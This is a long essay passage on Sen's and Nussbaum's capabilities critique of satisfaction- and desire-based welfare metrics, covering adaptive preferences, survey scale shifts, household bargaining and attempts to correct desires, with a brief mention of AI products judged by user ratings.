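# Contentment under deprivation: the capabilities critique of utility metrics, and what it implies for AI systems that score user welfare

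## What do utility metrics and capability metrics measure?

Suppose a woman eats too little to stay healthy but tells a survey interviewer that she is content with her life. An economist who goes by her answer will rate her well-being as high, while a doctor who weighs her will worry about her health.

Economists and moral philosophers have long disagreed about how to assess the welfare of people who are content despite deprivation. The best-known argument comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They hold that measures of satisfaction or desire make deprived people look better off than they are, because people who can expect little often learn to want little and complain little. They propose to ask instead what people are able to do and be, and Nussbaum has listed the abilities she thinks are central. Philosophers who identify welfare with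 happiness, or with getting what one wants, have replied to this criticism. The disagreement matters in practice because governments now survey their citizens' satisfaction, and companies judge their products, including AI systems, by users' ratings and how long users stay.

### Welfarism and the three senses of utility

A utility metric measures how well off people are using only their pleasure or satisfaction, the fulfilment of their desires, or their choices. The exclusive use of such metrics rests on welfarism. Sen (1979), in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, used this name for the view that once we know everyone's utility, we need nothing else to judge how good a situation is. Utilitarians are welfarists who add the utilities up, but someone who judged a society only by the utility of its worst-off member would also be a welfarist. If everyone's utility is the same in two societies,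 a welfarist must rank the two equally, and hunger in one of them matters only so far as it lowers somebody's utility. Someone who weighs pleasures and desires but also asks separately whether people are hungry, cold or oppressed is not a welfarist.

There is another way out of it. A woman who demands the same pay as the men beside her may rest her claim simply on the fact that she does the same work, whatever the effect on her well-being. The underfed woman raises the narrower problem of how to measure one person's well-being. (Some philosophers use "welfarism" more loosely, for the view that only well-being matters, whatever well-being turns out to be. In that sense somebody who measured well-being by health and schooling could still be a welfarist. Sen's sense is the one in use here.)

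Economists have used "utility" to mean at least three things, and Sen (1985) examined each of them in his Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living*.

The oldest view is that utility is pleasure or happiness. Jeremy Bentham understood pleasure very broadly, and the economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou preferred the similarly broad term "satisfaction". Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, though Sen thought it arguable that these states differ in kind and do not form a single quantity. The modern descendant of this view is the survey question that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Answering it involves judgement as well as reporting feelings, and Sen listed the work of Hadley Cantril, who devised a well-known version of the question, under "self-evaluation", which he kept separate from utility. But economists who analyse the answers generally read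 them as signs of an underlying level of satisfaction, and on that reading they are a utility metric.

Utility can also mean the fulfilment of desire, so that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Pigou valued desire mostly as evidence of satisfaction. He thought people desire most goods in proportion to the satisfaction they expect from them, so what they will pay can indicate both the desire and the satisfaction. He made an exception for satisfactions in the distant future, which he thought people judge poorly. Other writers have held that getting what one wants matters in itself, whether or not satisfaction follows.

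In the third sense, utility represents choice. If a shopper takes *x* when she could have had *y*, then *x* has the higher utility for her. Her choices give only a ranking, though some economists derive fuller numerical scales from people's choices among lotteries. They don't allow comparisons between shoppers, since each makes only her own choices. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, among others, tried to make such comparisons using imaginary choices, such as whether one would rather be this person or that one. Sen found the answers hard to interpret.

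He also distinguished two uses of utility, and the distinction matters for anyone whose feelings change over time. Utility can be the thing one wants to measure, or it can be a measure of something else, such as a basket of goods. Invented numbers can illustrate his example. In year one a person owns a modest basket and gets 6 units of satisfaction from it, while a better basket would have given her 7. By year two she has become harder to please. She now owns the better basket and gets 5 units from it, while the modest one would have given her 4. She prefers the better basket in both years, so her real income, measured by her own preferences, has risen even though her satisfaction has fallen from 6 to 5. If the years ran in reverse, she would lose goods, become easier to please, and end up more satisfied.

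Economists relied on utility so heavily partly because they inherited it. Leading writers from Bentham to Pigou took it for granted that any measure of welfare must rest on utility. It was also convenient, since purchases leave records, and Sen suspected that many of his colleagues believed choice to be the only thing about people that one can observe. Another reason was a worry about paternalism, and utilitarians still object that an economist has no standing to overrule a person's own utility. Finally, considering only each person's own ranking of her options let economists avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. As the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* on Sen's work observed, this meant they could draw no interesting conclusions about inequality.

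Survey data brought back comparisons of well-being. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in its guidelines *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) that close to 90% of its members had begun collecting life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys by 2023. It recommends using these data alongside data on income, health and other conditions, so a government can collect them without being welfarist. British guidance goes further by encouraging officials to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction.

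### Functionings and capabilities

Income, like contentment, can be a poor guide to the condition of someone like the underfed woman. Sen compares two poor people, A and B. A has a higher income and buys and eats more food, but also has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease, and ends up more undernourished and debilitated than B. Sen thought A clearly did not have the higher standard of living, despite being richer. How much good the same loaf does a person also depends on her size, whether she is pregnant or breast-feeding, how hard she works and how cold the place is. Writers in this tradition call the conditions that determine how much a person can get out of her goods "conversion factors".

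Some conversion factors are social. Adam Smith noticed that being able to appear in public without shame takes more expensive clothes and shoes in some societies than in others. So a person in a rich country may need a much larger income than a person in a poor one to achieve the same thing.

Sen uses "functioning" for something a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of her community. A capability is her real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not she does so. Freedoms that exist only on paper don't count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Her neighbour, who has a car but stays at home on election day, has the capability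 without the functioning.

Sen illustrates why unused freedoms should count with two starving people, one too poor to buy food and the other fasting for religious reasons. Their bodies are in the same state, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. For judging the standard of living, Sen was willing to rely mostly on functionings, which are closer to the life a person actually leads. But he thought that someone who keeps the life she would have chosen and loses every alternative has arguably lost something.

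Capability metrics include contentment, because feeling happy is itself a functioning. But it is one of many, and a high score on it does not make up for a low score on another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes a person without legs who, by some quirk, finds a bicycle delightful. A capability measure can record both her delight and her lack of transport.

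The drawback of capability metrics is that they don't give a single number for how well off someone is. If one person does better than another in some functioning and no worse in any, she is better off, without any need for weights. Otherwise the functionings have to be weighted, though the weights can be imprecise. Suppose some people count a unit of literacy as half a unit of health, and others as little as a fifth. They will still all agree that one unit of literacy and two of health is better than two of literacy and one of health.

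Sen used China and India as his worked example. World Bank figures from the early 1980s showed output per head growing 5.0% a year in China since 1960, against 1.3% in India. Projecting backwards from these figures implied that India had been far richer than China in 1960, which Sen called nonsense. The functionings were easier to interpret. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese adults could read, against about a third of Indian adults. But China had a major famine between 1959 and 1961 and gave its citizens less access to news. India did better on both, so anyone who wanted a single overall verdict had to decide how much each factor counted.

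### Why a deprived person may report little dissatisfaction

So the two kinds of metric give conflicting results for the underfed woman. Knowing why she answered cheerfully would help us decide which to trust, and her answer could have several quite different causes.

Her feelings may have adapted to being undernourished, so that she now feels fine, or nearly fine. *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, a 1971 paper by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, started the modern discussion of this kind of adaptation, which economists often call the hedonic treadmill. If her feelings did adapt, she is as content as she says.

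A deprived person may come to want less, but her wants don't always match her feelings. She may have stopped hoping for regular meals and still feel wretched, or she may feel cheerful and still want them badly. Sen also separates wanting from valuing. A poor person may not desire what she can't afford, because she has no hope of getting it and fears disappointment, yet on calm reflection she would still value it. Sen sees nothing puzzling in someone valuing a thing she has never had and has learnt to be satisfied without. Shrunken wants distort metrics of desire-fulfilment the most, since a person who wants little can easily get all of it.

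Or her answer scale may have shifted, so that her "8" now means less satisfaction than it once did. The steps on a 0-to-10 scale have no fixed size, and people seem to stretch the scale over whatever range they think is possible. In an experiment by the economist Bernard van Praag and colleagues, people asked to match ages to labels from "young" to "old" divided life expectancy at the time into equal blocks of 15 years. If people rate satisfaction the same way, a woman who comes to think that nobody like her lives well will lower her idea of a 10 and give the same feeling a higher number.

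Let *h* be how satisfied she feels and *r* the rule by which she turns that feeling into a number, so that the interviewer writes down *r*(*h*). Adaptation raises *h* while her circumstances stay bad, whereas a scale shift changes *r* and leaves *h* alone. Nobody can tell from the number alone which has happened. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, say that no study has yet definitively separated the two, despite many attempts.

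Prati and Senik use people's memories to detect changes in how they use the scale. A man might rate his life satisfaction at 5 in both 2018 and 2023, but in 2023 rate his life in 2018 at 7. If he remembers 2018 correctly, his scale has shifted, and his satisfaction has dropped by two points on the scale he uses now. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. When Prati and Senik correct for scale shift, they find that the invasion substantially reduced Ukrainians' satisfaction. They also found that most respondents think their own idea of a 0 or a 10 has changed over time, which is decent evidence that scales shift, but not of how far. The correction assumes that rescaling explains the mismatch between people's memories and their original answers. Richard Easterlin, who made the flat trend in reported happiness famous, offered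 another explanation, that people asked about their past feelings may judge their past circumstances instead.

Finally, she may not know how badly off she is, or may not want to admit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who are objectively very sick but sincerely say that their health is fine. It treats them as a case of adaptation, but someone who has never seen a doctor could say the same out of ignorance. Another person may know that she is hungry but not admit it to an interviewer or in front of her family. The OECD advises interviewers to question people in private because some questions are sensitive. It also reports that people give higher ratings on average by telephone than face to face, and that several recent studies found lower ratings on the web, though the web differences are sometimes too small to matter. People's answers evidently depend in part on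 how, and perhaps by whom, they are asked.

The arguments about contentment under deprivation, and the survey evidence that bears on them, depend on telling these causes apart, and more than one may be at work in the same woman. If her scale has shifted or she is afraid to speak, an instrument that could read her feelings directly would detect unhappiness that the survey missed, and someone who equates welfare with happiness could ask for a better survey. If her feelings have adapted, the instrument's reading would match her answer, and the disagreement would be over whether feeling content is enough to make an underfed person well off. Shrunken wants raise the same problem for those who equate welfare with getting what one wants. Ignorance falls in between, because her contentment is real but may not last once she sees a doctor.

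## Why does Sen say utility undercounts the deprived?

In the first of his 1985 lectures, Sen supposes that a deprived person really is satisfied. He argues that utility metrics still undercount this person by recording the deprivation as smaller than it is. His main argument does not assume that the underfed woman is mistaken about her life or afraid to speak.

Sen argues by elimination. To judge someone's standard of living, we have to decide which things are valuable in themselves, and then how valuable each is. If only pleasure is valuable in itself, then good health, a high income and a friendly bank manager (Sen's example) count only through the pleasure they bring. Utility can come in at either step, as the thing of value or as a way of valuing other things. It has three senses, so there are six positions to consider. Sen rejects all six, but only some of his reasons concern deprivation.

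### The six positions

Sen accepted that happiness is valuable but denied that it is the only thing that is. A man may be poor, exploited, overworked and ill, yet satisfied with his lot because of religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen could not believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He thought a person's standard of living cannot depend so little on the life they actually lead.

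Pleasure is also a poor measure of the value of other things. This objection applies to rich and poor alike, because anyone can still value something she has learnt to be happy without. Suppose a violinist goes deaf and, after some bad years, becomes as cheerful as she was before. She may still think hearing is worth a great deal, but measuring its value by her happiness would imply that it was worth nothing to her.

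One way to save the pleasure view is to broaden the idea of happiness so that nobody counts as "really happy" without certain achievements. The ancient Greek idea of *eudaimonia*, which covers much more than feeling pleased, suits this approach. Sen thought the approach sensible for someone who had to express every value as a kind of happiness. But nobody has to do that, because people can say that health matters without calling it a kind of happiness.

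Desire is more plausible than pleasure as a way of valuing, because wanting something is closer to judging it good. But people sometimes want what they don't value, and when they both want and value something, the value usually explains the desire. "I want it because it's valuable" is a good explanation, while "it's valuable because I want it" explains very little. Sen allowed exceptions, such as satisfying one's curiosity, where the wanting is part of the activity. He also allowed that other people's desires can give us reason to help them, since those desires are evidence of what they value.

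Deprivation can make the strength of people's desires poor evidence of what they value. People who have lost hope may stop wanting things they still value, so comparing how strongly two people want something can make the more downtrodden person seem to value it less.

The fulfilment of desire is also a poor account of value itself. By that measure, someone who wants two things and gets both has a better record than someone who wants ten and gets eight. Sen wrote that "the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute, the tamed housewife" may get the little they have the courage to want, but he refused to treat this as equal to the success of better-placed people who want a lot and get it.

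Sen argued that choice is a bad guide to anybody's well-being, rich or poor. Economists who define whatever a person chooses as having higher utility for her treat choosing and benefiting as the same thing by definition. But people also choose things for the glory of their football team or the sake of a great aunt, and these choices may have little effect on their own well-being. Sen expressly left the bias against the underdog out of this argument, because each person's choices rank only her own options and so give no comparison between people that could be biased. The bias does arise when economists compare what people will pay, because a poor person can offer less money for the same thing.

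Sen answered the charge that overruling a person's utility is paternalistic by saying that her assessment of her life is different from her happiness, desires and choices. If the deaf violinist says that her life has got worse, an economist who tells her it hasn't because she seems cheerful is the one being paternalistic. This seems right, but it helps less with someone who thinks hard about her life and sincerely concludes that she needs no more than she has.

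### The cheerful disabled man

Sen had used a similar case about dividing income in his 1979 lecture on equality. In it, a physically disabled man gets half as much utility from any given income as another man, whom Sen called a "pleasure-wizard". As an invented example, suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, and an income of *y* gives the pleasure-wizard √*y* units of utility and the disabled man ½√*y*. Each extra unit of income then adds less utility than the one before.

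To get the largest total utility, a utilitarian gives the pleasure-wizard 80 units of income and the disabled man 20, because at that split another unit would add equally to either man's utility. The disabled man loses twice, because he gets less utility from any given income and also receives less income. Sen did not claim that this must happen to disabled people. If extra money relieved the disability, it might add more to the disabled man's utility than to anyone else's, and a utilitarian would then give him more. The example applies only to someone who has less total utility and also gains less from each extra unit of income.

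Someone who wants to equalise total utility will do the opposite and give the disabled man 80 and the pleasure-wizard 20, which leaves each with about 4.5 units of utility. Sen discussed a rule with the same effect, called leximin, which first maximises the utility of the worst-off person, then that of the second worst-off, and so on.

Sen suggested that the disabled man might be cheerful because he has a jolly disposition, expects little, believes he will be rewarded after death, or accepts his disability as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. Suppose this cheerfulness adds about 3.5 units to his utility whatever his income. With 50 units of income each, both men then have about 7.1 units of utility, so someone who equalises utility will split income equally and give him nothing extra for his disability. He gets 30 units less than he would if he were not cheerful. A utilitarian still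 gives him 20 units, because his cheerfulness does not change how much utility he gains from an extra unit of income.

Equalising utility also has the opposite fault of rewarding people who are hard to please. Sen described people who need champagne and caviar to get the utility that others get from a sandwich and beer. Under leximin they would therefore receive a larger income.

The philosopher John Rawls avoided this by ignoring utility and comparing people's shares of "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, which he thought any rational person would want. But the disabled man may have as many of these as anyone else, so he gets nothing extra under Rawls's rule either. Rawls defended leaving such people out by arguing that hard cases arouse pity and distract our moral judgement. Sen answered that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite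 mistake. He thought the disabled man's claim to help rested on what he was unable to do, in this case move about, which neither his utility nor his goods reveal. Sen introduced the phrase "basic capabilities" for the things that a person should be able to do.

Much of Sen's argument depends on the cheerful disabled man having a claim to a wheelchair. Sen offered no proof of this and expected his audience to agree on seeing the case, as most people probably do. A welfarist might answer that a wheelchair would in fact make the man much happier, and that Sen rules this out only by stipulation. That is a fair point about most disabled people, but it doesn't tell us what to do when the stipulation is true. Sen also said that one could accept his criticisms of the rival rules without accepting basic capabilities as the replacement, and he thought Rawls was wrong to treat people's joys and sufferings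 as irrelevant.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Adaptation is only one of several distinct arguments that Sen makes against utility, as Qizilbash (2007) points out in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*. The common summary, that poor people adapt, leaves out the others. Sen's version of the adaptation argument also differs from the philosopher Jon Elster's, partly because Sen stresses that underdogs adapt to survive. Even the part of Sen's case about deprived people contains at least three claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

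One claim is that deprived people's own reports are bad evidence of how they are doing. This factual claim can be checked against doctors' examinations and death rates. Sen often cited a 1944 survey in which Indian widows reported far less illness than widowers, and The New York Review of Books notes that the Indian states of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh combined very low life expectancy with very little self-reported illness. But better health care can explain part of such a contrast, because as care improves, people start to notice minor illnesses they would once have ignored, so they may report more illness while having less.

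People can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen argued that undernourishment and disease harm a woman whether or not she thinks of her welfare as separate from her family's, so he rejected some writers' conclusion that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Still, as with a shifted answer scale, someone who believes that welfare is happiness can ask for better evidence of happiness.

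A second claim is that contentment isn't all that matters, even when it is real. No survey can settle this. Sen supports the claim with the example of a satisfied man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, and whom propaganda may have made content. It is hard to know which of these facts we are reacting to. We might object to the propaganda even if he were rich. We might also doubt that a sick and exhausted man is really happy, in which case we are no longer judging the example Sen describes.

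A cleaner test compares two people who live equally long and feel equally content at every moment, but one is well nourished and can read while the other is malnourished and illiterate. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters must say that their lives are equally good. If that seems wrong, the second claim is true, and it doesn't depend on the propaganda. Many people will find it wrong, though some utilitarians will not.

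Utilitarians have ways to resist Sen's argument. Qizilbash (2006), in *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill*, finds one in John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian who distinguished happiness from contentment and thought that happiness consisted partly in using certain capabilities. On that view, the satisfied man is content without being happy. Utilitarians can also use objective measures for practical reasons. Pigou wanted governments to define a national minimum by housing, medical care, education, food, leisure and safety at work, and expressly not by satisfaction. He meant to justify the minimum by its effects on utility, but gave up on working out those effects because he lacked the data.

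The third claim is that comparisons between people are biased against the underdog. The economist Lionel Robbins seems to have thought that nobody could compare the strength of two people's desires scientifically. Sen thought the comparison might well be possible but would still mislead, and wrote that the issue was "not impossibility, but distortion". Suppose a poor woman and a rich one value schooling for their daughters equally, but the poor woman has given up hope. Even an exact measurement of their desires will show that she wants it less.

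Sen gave no figures in the lecture for how general this bias is, and deprivation doesn't always weaken desire. Someone who missed lunch usually wants dinner more than someone who didn't, and a man who lost his savings last month may want money very badly. The claim is most plausible where deprivation has lasted long enough for people to stop hoping. The bias also matters less when we are deciding how to help one particular person. If all of a woman's desires have shrunk by half, their order is unchanged, and we can still learn from them whether she would rather have food or blankets. They mislead us about her only if some have shrunk more than others, for example if she has given up on school but still hopes for a new roof.

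### Ann, Bina and the food parcel

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how we use a utility metric. Ann eats 2,200 kilocalories a day and rates her life at 6 out of 10. Bina eats 1,500 and rates hers at 7. Suppose both need 2,100, rate their lives honestly, and use the scale in the same way. A charity has one food parcel, which will provide an extra 500 kilocalories a day. Ann wants it more, with a desire of strength 5 against Bina's 2, but it would raise Ann's satisfaction by only half a point and Bina's by 2 points.

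| How the charity decides | Ann | Bina | Who gets the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make their satisfaction more equal | 6 | 7 | Ann |
| Follow the stronger desire | 5 | 2 | Ann |
| Follow the larger gain in pleasure | 0.5 | 2 | Bina |
| Follow the larger gain in nutrition | 0 kcal short | 600 kcal short | Bina |

If the charity wants to equalise satisfaction, it should give the parcel to Ann, which would put her at 6.5 and Bina at 7. Giving it to Bina would leave Ann at 6 and Bina at 9. The charity should also choose Ann if it goes by strength of desire. A utilitarian would choose Bina, because that brings their combined satisfaction to 15 rather than 13.5. A doctor who disregarded their feelings would also choose Bina.

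Bina's contentment doesn't necessarily hide her need from someone who relies on utility. It counts against her if the charity compares how satisfied the two women are, but not if it compares how much more satisfied each could become, because a contented person may still get a lot of pleasure from a good meal. A utilitarian would favor the other woman only if years of hunger had also dulled Bina's response to food, so that the parcel would add, say, 0.3 to her satisfaction. She would then be in much the same position as the disabled man, with no shortage of utility and little to gain.

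Charities and governments rarely know how much each person would gain from help. Sen pointed out that if utility can be observed at all, an observer can see a person's total, but the effect of one more unit of income depends on what would happen if that person's income were different. A satisfaction survey gives the charity the scores of 6 and 7, but not the gains of 0.5 and 2. To find the gains, the charity would have to do something like give parcels to people chosen at random and survey everyone again later. Without such an experiment, it can easily end up helping whoever is least satisfied, and Bina loses under that rule.

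The date of the second survey would matter too. Bina might be delighted for a month, get used to eating properly, and be back at 7 within a year. Someone who added up her pleasure over that year might conclude that the parcel did her little good, although she would still be eating 2,000 kilocalories a day.

### How wanting little leads to getting little

Bina's low desires can affect how much she gets to eat in her own household, as well as an outsider's choice of who gets a parcel. Sen called the relations between men and women in a family "cooperative conflicts" because the members gain by living and working together but have opposed interests in how to divide the work and the food.

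Economists had already treated this as a bargaining problem of the kind the mathematician John Nash formulated in 1950. Two people can reach any of several agreements that are better for both of them than no agreement. Their "breakdown position" is what each would have without one. Nash proposed the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that position. Sen preferred the bargaining approach to models in which an altruistic head of the family shares everything out, or in which the family behaves like a single person. But he thought it wrong to assume that both people see their own interests clearly. He also thought that ideas about who deserves what affect the outcome.

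Sen therefore added what he called the "perceived interest response". If one person comes to attach less value to her own well-being and nothing else changes, any change in the agreement will be worse for her well-being. Sen stated only the direction of the effect, not a formula, but Nash's formula can be used to illustrate how it might work.

Suppose a husband and wife are dividing 100 units of food, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If each counts only their own food, the product of their perceived interests is largest when they get 50 units each. But suppose the wife also counts each unit her husband eats as worth a third of a unit of her own, while he still counts only his own food. At equal shares, her perceived interest is 50 plus a third of 50, or about 67, and the product is about 3,333. If he gets 75 units and she gets 25, her perceived interest is 25 plus 25, or 50, and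 the product reaches its maximum of 3,750. She gets half as much food as she would under an equal split because she takes his meals into account and he ignores hers.

If she valued everything at half its former worth, the agreement wouldn't change, because Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's interests. She loses out only if she undervalues her own food relative to something else at stake in the bargain.

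Sen distinguished a person's well-being from her success in pursuing her goals, which may include other people's good. A mother who goes hungry to feed her family may achieve exactly what she set out to do, and her choice may be admirable, but she is still worse off for being hungry, even if she cares about her husband and he is eating well. Sen also thought that attitudes like hers help to keep unequal arrangements going, and that acute inequalities often last by "making allies out of the deprived". A lack of protest in a household is therefore poor evidence that its members are doing equally well.

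Two other influences have the same effect. A person does worse if her breakdown position is worse, as it may be for a woman who has small children or never learnt to read. She also does worse if her family thinks she contributes less. Families tend to credit whoever brings in money, even when time-use surveys show women working very long hours.

The results of one bargain then affect the next. Whoever does well in the first round may get more schooling or a paid job outside the home, and so enter the second with more skills, a better breakdown position and a contribution that the family notices. Sen called this "feedback transmission" and thought it could continue from one generation to the next. The original cause of the inequality then matters less, because a disadvantage can sustain itself whatever started it.

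Sen's evidence for the harm was the number of women alive relative to men. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had about 93. At the average African ratio of 102, India would have had about 30 million more women. Within India, the ratio was 87 in Haryana and 88 in Punjab, where few women earned money outside the home, and between 96 and 103 in the southern states, where more did.

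These figures are strong evidence of deprivation, gathered without asking anyone how satisfied they were. They are weaker evidence for the perceived interest response. A woman who earns money has a better breakdown position and a more visible contribution as well as, perhaps, a clearer sense of her own interests, and the north and south of India differ in much besides women's work. Sen's account explains the pattern well, but we can't tell from the regional comparison how much of it comes from the way women see their own interests.

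Sen believed that those perceptions can change sharply when women take paid work or when the position of women becomes a political issue. Suppose the wife in the example goes through such a change and begins to count only her own food. Nash's formula now gives her 50 units instead of 25. Her perceived interest is 50 both before and after the change, so a metric that relied on it would show no improvement, although she is eating twice as much.

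## What does Nussbaum add to Sen's argument?

Everyone adjusts their wants to what they can get, and often this is sensible. To treat contentment under deprivation as suspect, we need to know which adjustments are bad. Sen mostly relied on cases where he expected readers to agree that something had gone wrong. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum gives an explicit criterion based on a list of things everyone should be able to do and be.

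Nussbaum had reached ideas like Sen's by studying Aristotle before the two began working together in 1986. Sen mainly used capabilities to compare how well people live. Nussbaum wants principles that every country could write into its constitution, so she has to say which capabilities a government owes its citizens. Her main question about desire is therefore whether people's existing wants are a good basis for such principles, but she thinks whatever makes them a bad basis also makes them a bad measure of how people are doing.

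### Three cases from India

Vasanti was in her early thirties when Nussbaum met her in Ahmedabad. Her husband gambled and drank, and he beat her. He had a vasectomy to collect a cash payment from the local government, so she had no children to help her. She eventually left him and earned a living by sewing. The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a union that also runs a bank for poor working women, helped her get a loan. During the marriage she thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and it did not occur to her that her husband was violating her rights.

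Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum for about forty-five years. She moved 500 to 700 a day, twenty at a time, on a plank on her head, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work for a while and then moved to lighter, skilled jobs that paid up to twice as much, but women were never considered for them. Her husband spent his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out, and left her to support the children and do the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not complain about any of this or think it wrong, because she took it to be the way things were.

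Near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, Nussbaum visited a village without a dependable supply of clean water, where the women she spoke to were badly undernourished. Before a government programme set out to change how they saw their situation, they had apparently felt no anger about it and did not think of themselves as malnourished. By the time Nussbaum met them, they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also washing more often and keeping flies off their food. When she asked what had changed most, they answered at once that they were cleaner.

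Nussbaum finds two stages in how women like these change. A woman comes to see that her situation is bad, and that she is a citizen with a right to a better one. Vasanti already knew her situation was bad and only had to learn that she had a right to something better. The women near Mahabubnagar had to learn both, and according to Nussbaum, so did Jayamma.

Either step can make a woman less satisfied even though nothing in her life has got worse. If a survey had asked the women near Mahabubnagar to rate their living conditions before and after the programme, the ratings would probably have fallen, and the programme would have looked like a failure. Yet Nussbaum reports that the women were happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back. They could honestly have rated the programme highly while rating their water supply lower than before.

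Nussbaum does not offer these stories as systematic evidence. She describes herself as a philosopher, not an empirical social scientist, and she met the women near Mahabubnagar after their views had changed, so her account of their earlier feelings is a reconstruction. It is also unclear whether Jayamma was content. In the book's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma feels she has a bad deal but sees no way of changing it. If so, Jayamma already knew her situation was bad and was more resigned to it than content. She might have given a low number if an interviewer had asked how satisfied she was with her wages. Some critics go further and deny that any of these women ever preferred her circumstances to better ones.

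### Between "subjective welfarism" and "platonism"

Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism, as she calls it, treats all the preferences that people now have as equal for political purposes, and bases public decisions on some way of combining them. This is narrower than welfarism in Sen's sense, because Sen's welfarist could choose to count only the desires that people would have if they were better informed. Platonism is Nussbaum's name for the view that what people want has no bearing on what is good. (Plato himself may not have held it.)

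Nussbaum thinks both views have decent motives. Subjective welfarists want to respect people and avoid imposing alien values on them, while platonists care about justice and know how often power and greed shape what people want. But she argues that a subjective welfarist has to conclude that Jayamma's unjust wage should stay as it is because Jayamma accepted it. A platonist has no reason to care that the women near Mahabubnagar are glad of the changes in their lives.

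The objection to subjective welfarism seems too quick. Someone who earns five rupees a day would probably like to earn more, whether or not she thinks her wage is fair, and a subjective welfarist can count that wish. The objection is stronger in the case of the women near Mahabubnagar, who did not know they were malnourished, because a subjective welfarist can't count a wish that someone doesn't have.

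Nussbaum names Milton Friedman as an economist who held the extreme view, but most economists want to correct people's desires before counting them, at least where people have their facts wrong. Christopher Bliss, who thought people should judge their own standard of living, allowed an expert to correct poor people who did not realise how unhealthy they were. That correction alone would deal with much of what had gone wrong near Mahabubnagar. So Nussbaum has to show that better information isn't enough, or that the further corrections economists propose are less neutral than those economists claim.

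### Harsanyi and Brandt on correcting desires

Harsanyi thought that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for her. But he distinguished her "manifest" preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her "true" ones, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. These true preferences are a version of informed desire.

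Nussbaum's objection concerns the state of mind needed for rational choice. Vasanti feared her husband and feared that she could not survive without him. Jayamma was used to thinking that men control the money. Neither seems well placed to choose rationally. But if we say that people choose well only when they are free from fear and traditional hierarchy and have a sense of their own worth, we are relying on ideals of how people should live together. Nussbaum thinks these ideals take Harsanyi far from his starting point, that a person's own wants decide what is good for her.

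She illustrates this with videos that SEWA members made about women doing things that their neighbours had thought impossible. One of the filmmakers, a vegetable vendor, said that the videos gave women the confidence to try new things themselves. Most of us would say that these viewers now have a better idea of what they want. We would not say this if the videos had taught them to stay indoors and to believe that women are meant to be beaten, though the process would have been much the same. Nussbaum thinks that we can tell the two cases apart only because we already value self-respect and economic independence.

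Harsanyi could explain part of the difference without appealing to such values. Fear makes people reason badly even about how to get what they already want, and a video that taught women they could not run a business would mislead them. He would have more trouble with a video that misled nobody about the facts but still left its viewers thinking less of themselves. He could not then call the timid woman misinformed, so he would need another reason to prefer the confident woman's wants.

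Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation, even when the people who felt them were well informed. He explained that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill and makes us all members of one moral community, in which the hostile part of a person has no claim to be heard. Nussbaum concludes that he was really moved by something like Kant's ideal of respect for persons. This part of her criticism is hard to answer, because a malicious wish is also a preference, and a fully informed person may keep it.

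The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. He wanted people to think clearly and repeatedly about the available facts, with nobody using authority, rewards, punishments or evaluative language to influence them. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy", and he called a desire rational if it would survive or result from it. He expected the process to remove desires based on false beliefs or untypical examples, as well as aversions that people learn from their culture rather than from experience, such as a horror of collecting garbage or of marrying someone of another race.

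Nussbaum also wants to get rid of these aversions. But an untutored child might also lack a hatred of cruelty or a love of free speech. If cognitive psychotherapy removed whatever people learn only from their culture, it would remove much that Brandt wanted to keep. She suspects that his liberal convictions determined the results.

In another of Brandt's examples, deprivation makes someone want more rather than less. A woman wrote to the advice column Dear Abby about her husband, who had grown up without a father during the Depression. He was now rich, but he wore second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought that early hardship had exaggerated the man's desire for money, and that understanding the cause would weaken it. Nussbaum asks how anyone could know that the desire was exaggerated without some idea of how much money ought to matter to a person. Brandt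 might answer that a desire is exaggerated if it would shrink under reflection, but then he would have to accept whatever reflection produced, even if it weakened desires he admired.

### Sour grapes

Nussbaum has four arguments against basing political principles on desire. Her argument from procedure grows out of problems with Harsanyi's and Brandt's views. She argues that any method we would trust to correct people's desires already contains moral ideas such as equal respect. Her argument from adaptation starts from Elster's account of adaptive preferences.

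Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In his essay *Sour grapes* (1982), he asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when people adjust those wants to what is possible. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them.

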